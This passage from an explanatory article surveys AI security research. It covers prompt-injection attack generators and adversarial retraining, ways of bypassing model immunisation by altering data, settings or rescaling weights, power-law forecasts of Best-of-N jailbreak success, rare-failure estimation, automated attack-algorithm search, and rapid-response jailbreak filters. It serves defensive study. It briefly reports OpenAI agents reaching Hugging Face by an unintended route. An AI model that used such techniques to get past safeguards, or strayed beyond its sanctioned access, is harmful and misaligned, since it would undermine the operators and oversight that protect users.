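He and colleagues think that the attack programs kept repeating tricks that had worked, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text, and *AutoPI* also cites this as a known problem. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick very well but remain vulnerable to others.

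To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a "dictionary" of up to 32 basic techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from a separate collection. If an attack program kept finding new techniques, this score should have risen during its run. The score levelled off at about 0.2 for RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, and it stalled or fell after the early rounds for PISmith. It reached about 0.6 for PIPETTE.

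PIPETTE gets this variety by rewarding the attacker with a bonus for new kinds of attack. Only successful attacks earn the bonus, which is 1 minus the attack's score against the current dictionary. An attack that the dictionary explains completely gets no bonus, and one that scores 0.25 gets 0.75. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so the bonus for a new trick soon shrinks and the attacker has to look for another.

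The effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of the number of attacks, because PIPETTE also found the most, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. A fair test would be to cut all three collections to the same number of attacks and compare the agents again. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause, and that nobody has checked the judging model's scores against human judgement.

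Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor boasts of testing its agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers may fairly ask how many were really the same attack.

### Keeping the agent useful

Retraining can also make an agent worse at its job. With no attacker present, Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 AgentDojo tasks before retraining and 15 after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack but not very useful. The low numbers of hijackings in the table's imitation rows therefore came with a drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed.

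PIPETTE's second half is designed to avoid this. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual words instead of only on the final result. For each word the agent writes, the trainers calculate how likely the same model would be to write it if told to ignore the planted instruction, and how likely if told to obey it. The word's reward, before scaling, is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The reward is negative for words that are more likely when the model is told to obey.

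With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 tasks, compared with 60 before any retraining, and Llama-8B completed 40, compared with 39. Fixed sets of injections succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on both models. The attacks that rewrote themselves hijacked three PIPETTE-trained models on at most 4 of the 40 hard tasks. The worst result was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which these attacks had hijacked on 37 of the 40 before retraining.

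These are impressive results, but a stronger attacker could probably do better. In the same tests, Meta-SecAlign, the defence that Nasr and colleagues broke 96 per cent of the time, failed on only 5 of the 40 tasks. Both groups used the same kind of automated search, though the tasks and other settings differed. He and colleagues' attacker was a small language model with 4 billion weights, and it broke even the unprotected Llama-8B on only 7 tasks. Since a defence known to be breakable did well in these tests, they can't show that another defence is secure.

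The attackers were also not told how the PIPETTE defence works, and learned about it only by watching how the agent responded. Knowing how a defence works can help attackers. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it.

The test tasks were not entirely new to the agents either. The practice tasks came from an extension of AgentDojo that has some of the same tools, such as email and banking, and some of the attackers' goals were similar, such as sending money to the wrong account. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, so they did not look for weaknesses that the retraining might have created.

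### Immunising published weights

Researchers also use "immunisation" to mean protecting models with published weights from harmful retraining. Model immunisation alters the weights before release so that such retraining fails, while the model still works normally and honest users can adapt it. The threat is misuse by someone who holds a copy of the model, which has little to do with hijacking an agent that someone else is running.

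The method has the same two levels as adversarial training. The developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the weights so that this retraining achieves as little as possible. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image generator. A user can ordinarily teach the generator to imitate Van Gogh by retraining it on a small set of his paintings, but this no longer works after immunisation.

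A real attacker is free to use a different procedure. Li and colleagues tested four immunisation methods on image generators and image classifiers, and one of the four on language models as well. They changed one part of the attack at a time:

- **The data.** The attacker collects other examples of the same thing, or alters the examples slightly.
- **The retraining.** The attacker changes a setting, such as how far each update moves the weights.
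- **The starting point.** The attacker rescales some of the weights before retraining, in a way that leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

The third change works because the model multiplies certain sets of weights together. Doubling one set and halving another leaves their product unchanged, just as 6 × 2 equals 12 × 1. The model behaves as before, but retraining now changes its weights in a way the developer didn't prepare for.

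All three changes take little effort, and they substantially weakened the protection. In many cases, the immunised model learned the forbidden skill nearly as well as an unprotected one, and in some it learned at least as quickly. Earlier tests had made the protection look stronger because they used attacks similar to the one the developer had simulated. In those tests, the protection from one method, IMMA, did carry over when the attacker switched between two common retraining techniques. Another method, CLAMP, was designed to last for thousands of retraining steps.

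Published weights are harder to protect than an agent that its developer still controls. The standard formula for adversarial training limits the attacker to a budget, e, but someone who has downloaded the weights can change any of them as often as they like. The developer can't see these attempts, whereas the developer of an online service can watch for failed attempts and release a corrected version.

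## Predicting new types of attack

Developers can immunise a model only against attacks they already have. A reliable forecast of the next attack would let them train against it, or remove the permission it depends on, before anybody used it. But "prediction" can mean at least three tasks, and policy documents tend not to distinguish them. SETS, for example, put the projection, prediction and forecasting of cyberattacks under one heading in India's 2020 plan.

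The least ambitious task in predicting attacks is to forecast when somebody will exploit a known weakness. Another is to forecast how often a known attack will succeed in ten thousand attempts instead of a hundred. The hardest is to predict a class of attack that nobody has described. Researchers have measured the errors in their forecasts of success rates, but forecasts of new classes still rely mostly on judgement.

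### When attackers will exploit a known flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each published flaw in ordinary software in the near future. A company with a thousand unpatched flaws can use these scores to decide which to fix first. The scores can be checked only in groups. If 200 flaws each have a score of 5 per cent, attackers should exploit about ten of them, so forty exploited flaws would mean the scores were too low.

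A scoring system that learns from past cases needs many separately identified flaws and a record of which ones attackers used. Both are scarce for AI. Such a system could treat a product flaw with a CVE identifier, such as EchoLeak, like any other software flaw. But people are already trying prompt injection in general, so there is no point in predicting whether anyone will try it next month. An owner needs to know whether a particular attack will be used on a particular product, and the answer may change each time the developer retrains the model.

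Records of real use are even scarcer, because AI companies keep their users' conversations private. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dated history of jailbreaks partly from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks in 2023 and voted on them. For each day, they picked jailbreaks at random, giving the more popular ones a higher chance.

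Votes on a hobbyists' website are a poor measure of what criminals do, but an exploit score for AI could include such votes, along with an attack's cost and the number of models it works on. The companies that run the models could produce better scores because they can count attempted attacks directly. To score attacks across the industry, they would have to share those counts and agree on names for the attacks, perhaps using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

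### From a hundred attempts to ten thousand

A tester may be able to afford 100 attempts per harmful request, while an attacker with a simple script can make 10,000. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, looked for a rule connecting the two. Their attack makes small random changes to a request that a model refuses, and keeps trying new versions until one works or the attempts run out. They used 159 harmful requests and checked apparent successes by hand. The success rate, here the share of requests that the attack broke within N attempts, approximately followed a power law:

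−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The numbers a and b differ between models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack broke 41 per cent of the requests within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. A curve through these two points has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left-hand side almost in half:

| Attempts per request | −ln(success rate) | Success rate | Basis |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
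| 100 | 0.89 | 41% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 62% | Formula |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 78% | Measured |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 88% | Formula |

Hughes and colleagues tested the rule by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the attack's success rate after many more. For text, the average error at 10,000 attempts was 4.4 percentage points. For requests in images and speech, the average errors at 7,200 attempts were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts are useful, but they were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

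*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why progress slows over repeated attempts by noting that some requests are much harder to break than others. A request with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt will probably be broken within a few dozen attempts, but one with a 0.01 per cent chance may withstand thousands. Attackers therefore tend to break the easy requests first, and the harder ones that remain take many more attempts.

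Feng and colleagues assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. Given the share that survived n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

survivors after N = survivors after n × (n/N)^α.

A small α means that many requests are almost immune. Suppose 100 attempts per request break 40 per cent of the requests and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, 0.6 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.24 of the requests should remain unbroken, so the success rate should be about 76 per cent. In tests that used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for the simple baseline.

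Comparing attacks on a single attempt can be misleading. In the same experiments, the random changes of Hughes and colleagues succeeded less often than a rival method against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt, but more often by the 15th.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. In his model, there are fewer extremely resistant requests than the power law implies. The exponent therefore grows slowly as attempts increase, and a forecast with a fixed exponent will eventually underestimate the attacker's success. This could explain why the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were too low for the weakest models, though Biroli tested only five open models, with 3 to 9 billion weights. He fitted his model to at most 100 altered versions of each request, and it predicted the results for 10,000.

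Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that the power law gives way to a faster, exponential rise. Once the attack has succeeded on every other request in a test set, the remaining failures depend on the hardest one. If each attempt on that request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The apparent change of law could therefore come from the small number of requests in the test.

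All these formulas describe an attacker who makes random changes without learning from the results. Biroli says his formula does not cover attacks that are revised along the way. OpenAI found that revising an attack breaks more targets, so a forecast that assumes random changes will probably be too low for a more skilful attacker.

### The most dangerous query in a million

A developer also needs to know whether any query a model receives after release will lead to a serious failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous query that turns up once in a hundred million. A test of a million queries has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but a service that handles ten billion will receive about a hundred of them.

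In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rare failures from tests in which none occurred. A query that a model refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, a chance they call the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same query many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model. They can therefore see how close the model came to failing even when a test produced no failures.

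The forecast uses the queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, Jones and colleagues expect

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

To find C and k, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores plotted against the logarithm of n. They then extend the line to make the forecast. The formula looks like the one for repeated jailbreaks, but it describes the single most dangerous query instead of the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds.

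Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent. The left-hand side falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. The forecast is 0.56 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1 per cent for the worst in 100,000. Provided that the line stays straight, the developer can therefore estimate the elicitation probability of a query 100 times rarer than any in the test.

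Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72 per cent and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error of a large factor could be a small absolute difference.

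Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key word, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half 75 per cent of the time. It also helped a tester choose between a cheaper attacking model and a better, more expensive one. The choice was right in 63 per cent of cases, while always picking the more common answer was right in 54 per cent. Where the choice made the most difference, the method was right 79 per cent of the time.

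These experiments took the test queries and the later queries from the same source and assumed an attacker who does not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts from real users marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

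Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. If one kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release, the line describes only the other kinds. No method that uses only common queries can solve this if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures lie close to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. This training does not help with queries unlike any the developer thought to include in it.

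*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids extrapolation by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often. The researchers create this unsafe version by altering the model's internal signals. They then collect its harmful answers and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This objection is stronger for an agent with real tools than for a model that only writes text.

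Developers are still looking for a good way to measure very rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of how people use its models loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

### Attacks nobody has described

Statistical forecasts need examples, and a type of attack that doesn't exist yet has none. Experts therefore have to rely on imagination, the system's design, or programs that search for attacks.

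SETS summarises a 2019 list by Kubovic and co-workers of eight ways in which criminals might use machine learning. They included writing malware, choosing victims, finding unknown flaws in software, and letting infected computers learn collectively. The idea about finding flaws has held up well, since AI models now discover them. But none of the eight is an attack on an AI system. Experts asked about "AI and cybersecurity" can easily produce a good list of attacks that use AI while overlooking attacks on AI systems, which are the relevant ones here.

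A more methodical approach is for a developer to list everything an outsider can write to or show the system, then ask what information the model takes from each input and what it could do as a result. For instance, many AI agents read product reviews. A review could contain an instruction or, as in agent data injection, false information about the page. A developer who had asked what else the agent treats as true about a review might have found that attack before researchers published it.

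The same questions work for machines. When engineers gave robots models that can read, every sign became a possible command. When an agent gains a memory, an attacker who can write to it once may be able to influence later tasks. This method needs no data, and it shows developers where to put a barrier even if nobody can predict the attack text. However, the list of possible attacks soon becomes too long to test, and the method doesn't show which ones attackers will find worthwhile. It also looks better in hindsight, because people remember the attacks it would have predicted and forget the suggestions that came to nothing.

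Programs can search for new attacks much faster than people. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write and improve attack algorithms. These algorithms search for a string of text that forces a model to give a chosen answer, and they need white-box access, which includes access to a model's weights. The researchers gave an agent the code and results of 33 existing methods. In each round, the agent wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next one.

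Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on 80 per cent of 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, compared with 48 per cent for the best existing method. Another new method succeeded every time against the largest version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing automated method. The agent had developed the new method on other models, with random text as the goal, so the method does not simply exploit a quirk of Meta-SecAlign.

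The improvements are impressive, but the agents mostly combined and adjusted parts of earlier methods, and the researchers acknowledge that "genuinely new ideas are rare". An agent that started with only one earlier method did much worse, even with internet access. The two best agents, built on models from different companies, independently reached the same idea. The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents, because an agent had to run a complete attack before it could learn anything from an idea.

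All the new algorithms belong to an existing class of attack, because they find better strings to exploit a weakness that researchers already knew about. The researchers had decided where the string would go and what it should achieve, as OpenAI had with GPT-Red. To discover a new class, a program would probably need to choose for itself how to enter a system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found a route that their testers had not intended, although it went through ordinary computer systems.

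Jones and colleagues point out that automated search can mislead by finding a failure so rare that no user would ever meet it, or by missing a common one because it searched the wrong part of the system. *Claudini* argues only that automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. This is reasonable because an agent that only recombines known attacks can still defeat a defence whose developers tested it against each of them separately.

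### Forecasts that can be proved wrong

The plan that SETS published also contained a forecast from Gartner, a research and consulting company, that through 2022, 30 per cent of AI cyberattacks would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. No available data could confirm or refute the forecast, even though it gives a number and a date.

The main difficulty is that "AI cyberattacks" is ambiguous. For attacks on AI systems, 30 per cent seems too low, because the three methods cover most of what researchers then studied. It seems far too high for attacks that use AI, such as phishing emails written by a language model. Nobody has a full count under either definition, partly because model theft and backdoors are easy to miss. The percentage also depends on which total is used. In the study of a commercial phishing detector, adversarial examples made up about 2 per cent of the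 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, but they must have been a far smaller share of everything it examined.

The forecast also left out prompt injection, the attack that led to the breach of Cline's publishing system in February 2026. A forecast that lists known classes of attack will tend to miss new ones, and readers can't tell from a percentage that a class is missing.

CAISI published its hijacking tests in January 2025, 11 months before Cline's developers put the vulnerable agent into service and 13 months before somebody released the unauthorised version of Cline. The type of attack was already known when CAISI tested it, so developers had even more warning than these dates suggest. One case proves little, but Cline's developers also had a researcher's warning about their particular mistake, so a better forecast would hardly have helped them.

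To be useful as evidence, a forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a source for checking whether the event happened. David C's warning that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection is sensible advice, but it has no date or probability, so it can't be scored. A forecast that could be scored might read: "By 31 December 2027, the AI Incident Database will list a case in which text on a public web page made an AI agent send money to a criminal. Probability: 60 per cent." A careful forecaster would also decide in advance how to score unclear cases, such as one in which the bank returns the money.

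A simple way to score the forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Because unlikely events sometimes happen, forecasters need to make many predictions before anyone can tell skill from luck.

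Jones and colleagues could do this because they made many forecasts and knew the outcomes. Their method underestimated how bad the worst query would be 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so theirs tended to overestimate. No comparable record exists for predictions of new attack classes, which are rare and seldom come with probabilities.

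### Responding fast instead

If nobody can reliably predict a new attack, developers might do better to notice it early and block it quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with six jailbreaking strategies. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the defender used these to retrain a filter that checks messages before they reach the main model.

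Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also changed each strategy in a way the defender had not seen, for instance by using a different code to disguise a request. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before.

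When the defender retrained the filter on copies of the original examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with only 1.3 per cent after retraining on the full set of imitations. Peng and colleagues needed many versions of each strategy because they wanted to block it thoroughly, whereas He and colleagues wanted variety.

Even the altered attacks were variants of strategies the filter had already been exposed to. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recover quickly from a new class of attack, but not that the filter would stop the first attack from the next new class. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to exploit it.

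Piet and colleagues later tested a related method on jailbreaks in the order they appeared. Their collection contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data and then left unchanged missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later, even though attackers were not deliberately trying to evade it.

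The researchers then had the detector label each week's messages and retrain on those labels, with no further human help. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 per cent, while the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless messages. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would flag 1,000 of them.

The detector could keep up because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's versions resembled earlier ones. Piet and colleagues found that it failed on completely new types, so they built a separate monitor that tests what a suspicious message does. The monitor removes the harmful request, attaches the rest of the message to other requests the model should refuse, and checks whether the model now answers them. It missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it caught some computer-generated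 attacks that the detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. Both methods still need testing against current agents and against attackers who know about them.

Fast response can also be combined with the search for new attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a filter against an automated attacker that keeps developing new jailbreaks, so the defender doesn't have to wait for real attacks to learn from. The filter caught an average of 95 per cent of unsafe material on nine standard tests, better than the filters it was compared with. It still missed an average of one unsafe item in 20, and standard tests can't measure how well it would handle types of attack that don't exist yet.

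The value of a fast response depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The unauthorised version of Cline was downloaded 4,000 times in eight hours. If downloads came at a steady 500 an hour, a correction within one hour would have spared about 3,500 computers. Peng and colleagues accept that speed is not enough when a single harmful output can do great damage. If one successful attack can delete a company's backups or make a vehicle swerve, the damage is done before the defender has an example to learn from.
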